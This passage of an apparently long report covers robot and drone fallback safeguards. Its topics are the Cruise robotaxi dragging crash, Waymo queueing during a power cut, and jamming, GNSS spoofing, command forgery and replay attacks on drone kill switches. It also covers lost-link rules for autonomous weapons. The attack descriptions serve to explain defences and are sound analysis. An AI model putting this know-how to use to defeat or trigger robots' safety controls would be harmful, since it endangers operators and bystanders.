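*Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* (McPhail, Furlong and colleagues, 2009) reports that Autosub3 completed six missions in January 2009, spending almost four days and travelling 510 kilometres under the ice shelf at Pine Island Glacier. The vehicle had no safe state to fall back on there, so the team relied mainly on modifying and testing it beforehand to make failure less likely. They had no way to rescue it, and any significant failure 60 kilometres into the cavity would have meant total loss. The fourth mission included what they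 call a close scrape.

### A taxi that moved after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi in the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the following sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

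| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses track of her, then recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
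| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. For a frontal collision, it should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, it followed its rules for a side impact and tried to move out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition, the stopped state described earlier. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph and injured her severely.

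The taxi's first failure was therefore a wrong diagnosis. It had also misjudged its location and was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. With a correct location, it would have had much less reason to move.

Koopman also faults the rule itself. The taxi had hit something that its software had identified as a possible person and then lost track of, yet it set off again after a twentieth of a second. He argues that a vehicle shouldn't move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. Staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If the rule had been to wait for them, a wrong diagnosis would have done far less harm.

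Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted the taxi to pull over quickly because of fierce criticism of earlier incidents in which its stranded taxis had blocked traffic. That concern was understandable, but waiting a minute on a city street at half past nine in the evening would have caused little delay.

None of the self-checks described earlier would have stopped this taxi from moving off. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated the causes, found no failed hardware or software. Once the taxi was moving, the wheel-slip check stopped a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30 metres, although its designers had meant it to detect a loss of control over the vehicle's movement and it could not recognise a trapped person.

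Accounts differ on how well the taxi perceived the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman, working from the same investigation, shows that the tracking broke down two seconds before the impact. Both statements can be true of different moments, but the later one mattered more for the decision to pull over. Koopman also reports that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

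Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main investigation report, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, as Smith (2024) points out. Exponent's report has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The basic sequence of events is still credible, since it includes many facts that embarrass the company.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said the company hadn't told them about the dragging. On 7 November, Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covering the software in 950 vehicles. The company acknowledged that its collision detection could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped.

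### When every car asks at once

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a rule that made Waymo's driverless taxis wait for human confirmation left taxis stopped in the streets when requests surged. The same kind of rule looks prudent after the Cruise collision.

A request for confirmation is itself a fallback action. The car has come across something it can't resolve with enough certainty, so it asks a person and holds until the answer arrives. This works while the staff can answer faster than the cars ask. If requests arrive at a rate of λ per minute and staff can answer μ per minute, then whenever λ is larger than μ, the number of waiting cars after t minutes is

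(λ − μ) × t.

Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening, with 10 requests a minute, a car rarely waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, 200 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes. Each stopped car may also hold up others, which can lead to more requests.

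The failure was in the design of the decision tree. Referring a decision to a person works only if someone is free to answer, but in a power cut every car in the area faces the same decision at once.

This explains why Koopman's advice can be right for collisions but a bad model for dark traffic lights. Collisions are rare and seldom involve several taxis at the same time, so a small staff can deal with each one immediately. When an event affects a whole district, the operator needs a rule that doesn't depend on a separate answer for each car. A supervisor could confirm once that the lights are out and send that answer to every taxi nearby, although this depends on the network that connects the cars. A car could also treat an unanswered request like a lost link and, after a timeout, take a next step such as crossing as it would at an all-way stop or moving to the kerb. To do this, it would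 have to recognise a dark signal reliably without help.

### What reaches the public record

All five incidents became known for reasons that had little to do with how common such incidents were. The X-47B was making the first carrier landings by a drone, in front of invited guests and reporters. The Fire Scout strayed towards Washington, but even then the New York Times story about it did not appear until 25 August, more than three weeks after the flight. The same fault over open sea might have led only to a software correction.

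Cruise nearly left the most important fact, the dragging, out of the record. The video it showed journalists ended at the moment of impact, and its first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Anyone compiling statistics from those reports would have listed a taxi that braked hard after another driver's collision, and would have counted that as a fallback action that worked.

Reporting of this kind distorts estimates of how often fallback actions fail. Suppose that robots carry out 10,000 of them and 20 go wrong. If the press covers half of the failures and one in every 2,000 successes, the public learns of ten failures and about five successes. Two-thirds of the known cases are then failures, although the true rate is 0.2 per cent. Readers can't work out the true rate from the published cases unless they know how likely failures and successes each were to be reported.

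Operators' logs are a better guide than news reports, and Autosub3's log includes several aborts that no newspaper would have covered. Griffiths and Trembanis looked for figures from other underwater vehicles, with limited success. One manufacturer, Hydroid, believed that none of its 150 or so vehicles had been permanently lost, though one was missing for ten months. Eight of the first ten Seagliders, a type of long-range underwater glider, were lost, as were two of the next twelve. These figures came from personal conversations and cover only losses. They don't show how many times a vehicle aborted, whether anything dangerous was wrong when it did, or whether the abort saved it.

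Even a complete log would miss some errors. People notice a false trip because the robot comes home early or stops in the road, but a failure to trip often goes unnoticed. If a drone's lost-link timer is broken and the radio comes back a few seconds after the timer should have tripped, the flight continues normally, and the owner has no reason to check the timer.

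## Can an attacker trigger or block the kill switch?

The calculations so far cover only accidental lost links and bad readings, but an attacker can also cause them. Behzadan (2017) argues in *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* that automatic fault handling "adds yet another attack surface" to a drone, because anyone who can imitate a fault can trigger the response to it.

An attacker may want to trigger the robot's fallback action, give the robot a false position during that action, or forge or block a termination command. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise, can trigger the fallback by cutting the link, and can also block a termination command. Giving the robot a false position usually takes spoofing, which means transmitting counterfeit satellite signals that a receiver accepts as real. To forge a command, the attacker has to send a message that the robot accepts as its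 operator's.

### Forcing a reaction

An attacker who jams the link can block every stop command if the robot is designed to keep running when it loses contact. If the robot is designed to react to lost contact, jamming triggers that reaction instead. No timeout prevents both attacks. In the earlier model of random outages, a ten-second timeout caused a false trip about once in 25 hours, but an attacker within range can cause one at will by jamming for slightly longer than ten seconds.

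Deliberate interference also undermines calculations that treat faults as independent. Suppose a drone accidentally loses its link on one flight in 100 and its satellite position on one flight in 100. If the faults are independent, both occur on about one flight in 10,000, and a designer might accept terminating the flight when that happens. An attacker who jams both signals can cause both losses on any flight.

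The harm an attacker can do by triggering the switch depends on how it responds. An attacker can destroy a healthy drone if the switch terminates the flight whenever there is doubt, but can only waste a flight if the switch sends the drone home. In the quarry example, an unnecessary return had a penalty of 1 and an unnecessary termination had a penalty of 100.

Even a mild response to lost contact can help an attacker. Behzadan gives the example of a drone that hovers, which jamming can hold in place so that it is easier to shoot down or capture. He considers a military drone that destroys itself on capture a more severe case, since an attacker who manipulates its sensors could make it detect a capture that hasn't happened and destroy itself. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists self-destruction, along with returning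 to base, as a way to keep a cut-off drone out of enemy hands. The designer has to weigh the secrets that self-destruction protects against the drones it might destroy needlessly.

Leaving out the fallback doesn't solve the problem. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports tests on the Crazyflie, a very small drone with no safe mode. When the researchers disrupted its link during autonomous flight, it crashed.

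A fixed reaction to lost contact is easier for reviewers to check and for airfields to plan around, but an adversary can plan around it too. Someone who knows that a drone flies straight home after ten seconds without contact knows where to wait for it. An operator can reduce this advantage by having reviewers approve several routes and landing sites, keeping the list private, and letting the drone choose among them at random. With four equally likely sites, an adversary who can watch only one will be in the right place a quarter of the time. However, reviewers then have to check four sites, and someone has to keep them all clear.

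### Misleading a robot on its way home

Most drones need satellite positioning to return. According to *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, an attacker who jams it can cause a returning drone to crash or make an unmanaged landing. Spoofing can be harder to detect because the receiver still reports a good fix. Vagal and colleagues note that commercial drones also rely heavily on satellite measurements to detect when they cross a geofence. Spoofing can therefore defeat the fence, either by triggering a landing or motor cut with a false position outside it or by hiding a real crossing with a false position inside.

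The best-known alleged case is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that Iran captured in 2011. The US lost contact with the drone, and Iranian television showed it largely intact that December. The date of the loss is uncertain. US officials told one publication it was 29 November, but other accounts give 4 December.

The cause of the drone's loss is disputed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* quotes an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone. He said Iranian specialists jammed its communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false position data so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. He said they did not need to break into the control link. If he was right, protecting the operator's commands better would not have prevented the capture.

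US officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reports that they suspected the navigation system and had no evidence of hacking, but adds that it was unclear how they would know. They also struggled to explain why a drone that had supposedly crashed was in such good condition. Schneier (2011) wrote in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone* that the drone's fail-safes seemed to have failed, since it would otherwise have flown home.

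The Iranian account also faces a technical objection. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) calls it "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to counterfeit. The paper mentions a conjecture that the drone switched to civil signals when it lost the military ones. No public evidence confirms this, but any fallback that relies on a less protected sensor would have the same weakness.

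Accounts also conflict on whether the drone could destroy itself. Government Executive reports that officials had hoped it would, and that some of its software was set to corrupt itself if the drone's communications equipment did not receive the proper queries. According to a news report carried by UAS Vision, officials had previously said these drones had no self-destruct mechanism.

In June 2012, Shepard and colleagues tested spoofing on their own civil drone at White Sands, a US missile range, with the government's permission. Counterfeit signals made the hovering drone descend, and a safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The team controlled the drone briefly but found precise control difficult. The test showed that an attacker could mislead a civil drone, but it did not confirm the Iranian story, because the test drone used unencrypted signals.

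### How common interference has become

Satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so interference can easily overpower them. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) reports, using data from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, that the share of flights reporting interference has risen rapidly since 2022. The affected areas have spread from north-eastern Europe to the Mediterranean. *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (2025) cites OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, as reporting a 500 per cent increase in spoofing incidents in 2024.

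Many of the affected receivers were probably not targets. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) attributes much of the disruption to civil shipping and aviation to electronic warfare in nearby conflicts. A survey drone near such a conflict could lose satellite positioning even if the forces involved didn't know it was there.

In April 2025, the UN agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping jointly urged governments to protect satellite navigation from harmful interference, but none of them can force a government to stop interfering. Designers should therefore expect interference during normal operation in the affected regions.

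These figures come mostly from airliners, which fly high enough to receive signals from distant transmitters, so they don't give the rate for robots. Hills may shield a drone at 100 metres from the same transmitter, or the drone may be much closer to it. Researchers are still improving ways to count the events. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes detecting them from abrupt inconsistencies in the positions that aircraft broadcast.

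### Checking the position and doing without it

Many receivers already discard a satellite signal that disagrees with the others. This check failed in the White Sands test because the counterfeit signals all agreed with one another. Humphreys described the test to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2012 and compared several stronger defences:

| Defence | Benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
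| Measure the total signal power | Cheap and simple | Can miss a subtle attack |
| Use several satellite systems and frequencies | The attacker has to imitate more signals | Needs software to compare them, and some receivers cost several times more |
| Use several antennas | Very effective if nobody can tamper with them | Extra equipment, cost and weight |
| Add digital signatures to civil signals | Any suitable receiver can check the source | Up to five minutes between checks of each signal |
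| Compare with military signals over a network | Detects spoofing in less than two seconds | Needs a constant connection and a lot of computing |

The military comparison does not help a robot that has lost its link. A network could also speed up the signature check by sending the keys over the command link, but jamming that link would remove this advantage. At 12 metres per second, a drone flies 3.6 kilometres in five minutes.

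Signed signals are still uncommon in civil drones. The European Union has promoted a signature service called OSNMA for its Galileo satellites, and *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a 2020 EU page on it. To use the service, a robot needs a receiver that can check the signatures. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) states that only military systems have signed signals, which seems too strong given OSNMA.

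A robot can also check its satellite position against its accelerometers, which need no outside signal. Humphreys estimated that an attacker could fake about five times as much acceleration on a small drone without being detected as on a large aircraft, which has better sensors. Behzadan considers sensors of that quality too expensive for most small drones. Cameras can provide another check, but an attacker can blind or deceive them.

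These comparisons can detect an attack, but the robot must then respond safely. Safeguard cuts the motors when its satellite sources disagree, so interference alone could bring down a healthy drone. A better response would not rely on the suspicious position.

Rigoni, Scremin and Conti (2024), in *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack*, propose a lightweight method for returning a drone to its take-off point without satellite positioning. They report that it performs well even in wind, which is the main difficulty. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, offers the hypothesis that a drone could return by recording its manoeuvring commands and carrying out the opposite of each in reverse order. Wind would push such a drone off course. If it flies out for five minutes and back for five in an uncorrected wind of 2 metres per second, it ends up 1,200 metres from home, because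 the wind carries it the same way on both legs.

### Proving who sent a command

To authenticate a command, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message. The robot checks the code and rejects the message if the code doesn't match. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), version 1 of MAVLink has no such protection, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can insert commands. Version 2 offers authentication as an option. Heartbeats need the same protection, because forged ones could keep the timeout from running out after the real operator has gone silent.

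A code alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and replaying it later. A termination command recorded during last month's test would still carry a valid code. The usual remedy is to put a counter or the time in each message and have the robot reject old ones. The robot must then save its counter across restarts or keep an accurate clock. If the clock relies on satellite signals, an attacker may be able to shift it by spoofing them, and the robot could then reject a genuine command as out of date.

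Authentication also takes time. *TBRD* (2025) describes a system for authenticating the identity messages that drones broadcast, which cuts signing time from 1.2 seconds with ordinary digital signatures to about 10 milliseconds. A 1.2-second delay would make once-a-second heartbeats impossible. It might be acceptable for a termination command, which an operator sends rarely, although a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel another 24 metres in that time.

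An authenticated command can still be harmful. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) makes this point about SMACCMPilot, an autopilot designed to accept only authenticated and correctly formed messages. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) gives the example of a ground station controlled by a disgruntled employee. It proposes checking during operation that messages follow formal rules. Such rules could reject a motor cut in normal flight but would have to allow it in a real emergency.

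The operator should therefore put similar limits on who can terminate and who can change the settings that control the fallback. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) notes that users can set a drone's home position and geofence through MAVLink, the same interface they use for ordinary commands. An attacker who changed the home position would redirect the drone's next return without forging a termination command. The drone could refuse such changes in flight, but if it took off from a ship, it might then return to where the ship used to be.

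### Protecting the switch itself

An attacker with physical access may not need to send any commands. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) warns that someone who rewrites a drone's firmware, its built-in software, can take complete control. It adds that parts compromised during manufacture or delivery may be hard to detect once the mission has begun. *Glitch in the Sky* (2026) finds that physical interference with a flight controller could make it ignore a critical sensor failure, because PX4's failsafe logic runs in the same firmware as the flight controls.

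A separate safety unit, a sealed case and a record of who has handled the robot make tampering harder. The start-up checksum described earlier helps only if the attacker can't replace the expected value along with the file. A digital signature is stronger, since the attacker would need the manufacturer's key to forge one.

These protections add weight and cost, and they can obstruct the owner. The student could find the mistake in PX4's termination code because the code was public. A manufacturer can publish its code and still require a signature before it runs, but then an owner who finds a dangerous fault has to wait for the manufacturer to sign the fix.

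### Lost and stolen keys

MAVLink 2 requires all devices in a network to share one key, so a thief who extracts it from one drone can send commands to the rest. If each of n drones has a probability q of leaking its key in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a shared key leaks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For 200 drones and q = 0.1 per cent, the chance of a leak in a year is about 18 per cent, and a leak exposes the whole fleet. If each drone has its own key, the same thefts expose an average of 0.2 drones a year, compared with 36 for the shared key. But the owner then has to manage 200 keys, and a drone whose key is lost will reject its operator's termination command.

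With public-key signatures, the operator signs commands with a private key, and each robot stores only the public key needed to check them. An attacker who captures one robot therefore finds nothing on it that could be used to terminate the others. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) recommends public-key methods for exchanging keys and faster shared-key methods for the messages themselves. The private key is still a single point of failure. If the operator loses it, nobody can remotely terminate the robots that depend on it, and anyone who steals a copy can terminate them all.

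An operator could instead give keys to three people and have the robot require signatures from any two. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen and a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable when needed. By the two-of-three formula used earlier for sensors, the chance of each problem defeating the system falls to about 0.03 per cent, provided the failures are independent, which they would not be if all three keys were kept in one office safe. Finding a second person also takes time, and in 15 seconds a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 300 metres.

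Short-lived keys limit the damage from a theft. The *TBRD* system creates keys for one mission and keeps them in a protected part of a mobile device's processor. A key for termination commands would have to remain valid for longer than the longest possible flight, or it could expire while a delayed drone was still flying, and the operator could no longer stop it. Replacing a stolen key before it expires is harder, because a robot that is out of contact can't receive the new key and will continue to accept the old one.

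An on-board kill switch offers some protection if the operator loses the key used to sign termination orders. The operator can still turn off the transmitter, and when the timeout expires, the robot will carry out its lost-link reaction unless an attacker can forge the heartbeats.

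## What should a weapon do when it loses its operator?

Since 1907, treaties have required some unattended weapons to disarm themselves. Under that year's Hague Convention on contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so if it misses its target.

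The one-hour limit is an early example of a timeout, although the mines had no radio link. In a current of half a metre per second, a loose mine drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour, so most of the danger stays near where the minelayer released it. The convention covers only contact mines, so its literal wording excludes magnetic mines, which navies developed later.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially harmful arms, sets numerical standards for land mines. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, self-deactivation, which permanently disables it by exhausting a part it needs, such as its battery. After 120 days, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work.

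Of 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could therefore be live after a month, but no more than ten after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1 per cent of cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Sharing a part can help, because if one battery powers both the self-destruct mechanism and the fuze, a flat battery that stops the mine from destroying itself also stops it from working as a mine. The mine still contains explosive, so a clearance team has to treat it as live.

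The protocol lets armies lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism, but only inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. In effect, human supervision can replace automatic disarming. If enemy action forces the army out of the area, it no longer has to maintain the fence or the guards. The mines then stay live with nobody watching them, which is the danger that a lost-link rule should prevent.

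### The American rule of 2012

Unlike a mine, an armed drone can search for a target. The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone activates them.

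The 2012 directive explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack any target an authorised person had not already selected. The weapon could still fly home, keep watching, or finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen.

The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which need no link to select a target. It also allowed an exception for semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon outside the directive's standard categories could go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before it entered service.

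### What became of the rule in 2023

In January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the directive with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which lacks the clause on lost communications. But Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Arms Control Association also found the new version remarkably similar at first reading.

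Some of its effect remains in the glossary, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone that selects new targets when its link fails therefore has an autonomous mode, and its developers normally need approval from senior officials.

The two versions lead to these results when a weapon loses its link:

| What happens after the link is lost | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
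|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank an operator selected | It may continue | It may continue |
| A semi-autonomous drone finds a tank nobody selected | It must not attack, under the explicit clause | It must not attack, under the definition |
| An approved autonomous weapon finds a tank within its limits | It may attack | It may attack |
| The same weapon can't finish within its set time | It must end the attack or seek an operator's input | It must end the attack or obtain an operator's input |
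| The same weapon can't stay within its set area | No explicit rule | It must end the attack or obtain an operator's input |

"Terminate" has a narrower meaning in the directive than in a drone manual, because the weapon has to call off its attack but doesn't have to crash. The 2023 change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the link is down. A weapon that sends a request over a jammed channel has sought input but not obtained any, so under the new wording it can only call off the attack.

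However, losing the link does not trigger this rule, which limits where and for how long the weapon operates. Suppose a commander sends an approved autonomous weapon to search a valley for 30 minutes, and it loses contact after one minute. It may keep selecting and attacking targets there for the remaining 29 minutes, provided it can stay within its constraints.

If a weapon searches for targets after the link fails, its attack also doesn't count as semi-autonomous just because the operator approved a whole category of targets beforehand. Under the 2023 glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a model of tank does not.

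The definition is still a weaker safeguard than the old clause, because it describes what a weapon is intended to do, whereas the clause required designers to plan for one particular fault. The 2023 directive does require designers to minimise failures, and its definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming. A reviewer can therefore ask what happens when the link drops, but the weapon no longer has to respond in the way the 2012 version required.

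The exemptions from senior review leave another gap. They cover some operator-supervised autonomous weapons, including those that defend bases, crewed ships and, since 2023, uncrewed vessels against incoming equipment such as missiles. By definition, the operator of such a weapon must be able to intervene even after a failure. If the operator supervises an uncrewed boat's gun over a single radio link, jamming that link makes intervention impossible. On a strict reading, the gun then no longer fits the exemption, but the directive doesn't specify whether it has to stop firing.

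Unlike the mine protocol, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It tasks a senior official with setting minimum reliability thresholds. It also states that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The Pentagon thus accepts some risk of attacking the wrong thing so that its weapons can still fight.

### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that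 the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

There was no public sign of a new directive by early December. The Pentagon was meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for nominating its commander and reaching initial operations by October 2027. None of the deadlines that Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* concerns the directive.

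A revision could exist without being public. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without disclosing it. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also advises caution about relying on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

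Monitoring needs a working link, so a system that depends on it must have another safeguard for when the link is down. The June memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but two of its provisions are relevant. The first requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Without a link, only equipment on board can take that action. The second requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. The memorandum's reference to contract clauses suggests that suppliers are the main concern, but taken literally, the requirement counts against any weapon that an enemy can stop by jamming.

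Definitions may matter as much as any new rule. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discusses the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The 2023 directive restricts semi-autonomous weapons mainly through how it defines them, so a looser definition could remove what is left of the 2012 protection without mentioning communications.

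Congress could set limits of its own. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that emphasises human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would make the Pentagon tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons, but doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. Negotiators were still working on the final version late in the year, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

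### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the same UN convention as the mine protocol, in a group of experts that decides by consensus. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the targets a weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A 2025 draft from the group's chair listed self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation among the ways to apply such limits. Self-neutralisation makes a munition inoperable without blowing it up.

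The 2025 draft has no figures comparable to the mine protocol's 30 days or 10 per cent, and it is not binding. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The mechanisms are less controversial than the rest of the subject. In a 2018 paper for the group, the United States presented them as a humanitarian benefit of autonomy because they reduce the number of live munitions left behind after a battle. But they only limit how long a weapon remains dangerous, so a drone that destroys itself after 30 minutes without contact can still attack a bus during that time.

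Official standards for human involvement don't settle that problem either. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate levels of judgment and care. A government could argue that setting a time and an area before launch meets both standards.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, wants a stricter test. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control and those that target people. It lists a person's ability to intervene after activation among the features that make control meaningful. A weapon that keeps searching for targets after its link fails lacks that feature, whatever limits its commander set beforehand. The organisation also argues that a machine can't weigh civilian harm as a person can, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes.

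Some of the doubts are about current technology. NDTV reports that Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better technology could remove this objection, but not the one about responsibility.

### Does stopping give the enemy a sanctuary?

The main military objection to a strict lost-link rule is that the enemy can exploit it. If every weapon stops attacking when it loses contact, the enemy can use a jammer to protect an area from attack by them. A jammer that breaks links within 10 kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres. The enemy could keep missile launchers there and fire them at cities that the stopped weapons were supposed to protect, so a rule meant to spare civilians could lead to civilian deaths elsewhere.

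The sanctuary is only partial if the rule resembles the American one of 2012. Such a rule mainly protects mobile targets that no operator has selected, such as a launcher that hides in a forest and drives off after firing. It doesn't protect a bridge or a bunker, because an operator can select a fixed target before launch, or a tank that the weapon is already following. The attacker may also be able to locate the jammer by its signal and make it the first target.

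Those are also the targets that a machine is most likely to confuse with something else. Suppose a weapon's software recognises 95 per cent of enemy vehicles but mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for enemy ones. The number of civilian vehicles in the area makes an enormous difference:

| Place | Enemy vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Enemy vehicles selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Share of selections that are wrong |
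|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front line | 20 | 5 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Road near a town | 2 | 100 | 1.9 | 2 | 51% |

The same software is almost always right in the desert but wrong about half the time near the town. With a working link, an operator could check each picture and reject many of the mistakes. The sanctuary objection is therefore much stronger for open desert or a sea area without merchant ships than for a populated district. The figures also hold only if the enemy doesn't adapt. If the enemy disguises its launchers as lorries, the software will miss more of them, and retraining it to catch the disguise would probably make it select more real lorries.

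### Losing permission to attack without stopping

Under Oktenli's proposal, described earlier, a jammed weapon could lose permission to attack but continue to navigate and observe. A jammer could still prevent new attacks, but it couldn't hide what was happening inside the sanctuary.

Reduced permission works well for fixed targets but poorly for fast-moving ones, because the information can be stale by the time another weapon acts on it. Suppose a drone finds a launcher at the centre of the jammed area. At 30 metres per second, it needs about five and a half minutes to fly 10 kilometres out of the jamming and report it. A second weapon flying in from the edge at the same speed takes another five and a half minutes. A bunker will still be there, but a launcher driving at 10 metres per second will be more than 6 kilometres away.

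Designers can reduce the problem by keeping some form of contact with the operator. A drone that unspools an optical fibre behind it doesn't depend on radio, and a chain of relay aircraft can carry messages out of the jammed area. A fibre can snag and the enemy can shoot down a relay, but while the link holds, a person can go on making the decision, and the question of whether the weapon should stop or continue without one doesn't arise.

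Attacking a target that the operator has already selected is a harder case. An operator who approved an attack on a parked tank might call it off if a bus stopped next to the tank. The law of war requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would cause excessive civilian harm, but an operator who has lost contact with the weapon can't see the bus.

The danger grows with the time since a person last looked. If civilians arrive near the target at random, on average once every 20 minutes, the chance that at least one has arrived after t minutes is

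1 − exp(−t/20).

That is about 5 per cent after one minute and 39 per cent after ten. A missile a few seconds from impact should normally continue, since little can have changed and a sudden diversion could send it somewhere worse. A weapon with ten minutes left to fly needs either a way to check for civilians itself or a limit on how old the operator's approval may be. Neither version of the American directive sets such a limit, although a commander can set a time limit for the whole engagement.

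A sensible arrangement would give each function its own condition:

| Function | After the link is lost |
|---|---|
| Navigating and avoiding collisions | Continues |
| Observing and recording | Continues |
| Attacking a target an operator selected | Continues until the approval reaches its age limit |
| Selecting and attacking new targets | Stops, unless commanders have approved it for that area and time |
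| Keeping the warhead armed | Stops when no permitted target remains |

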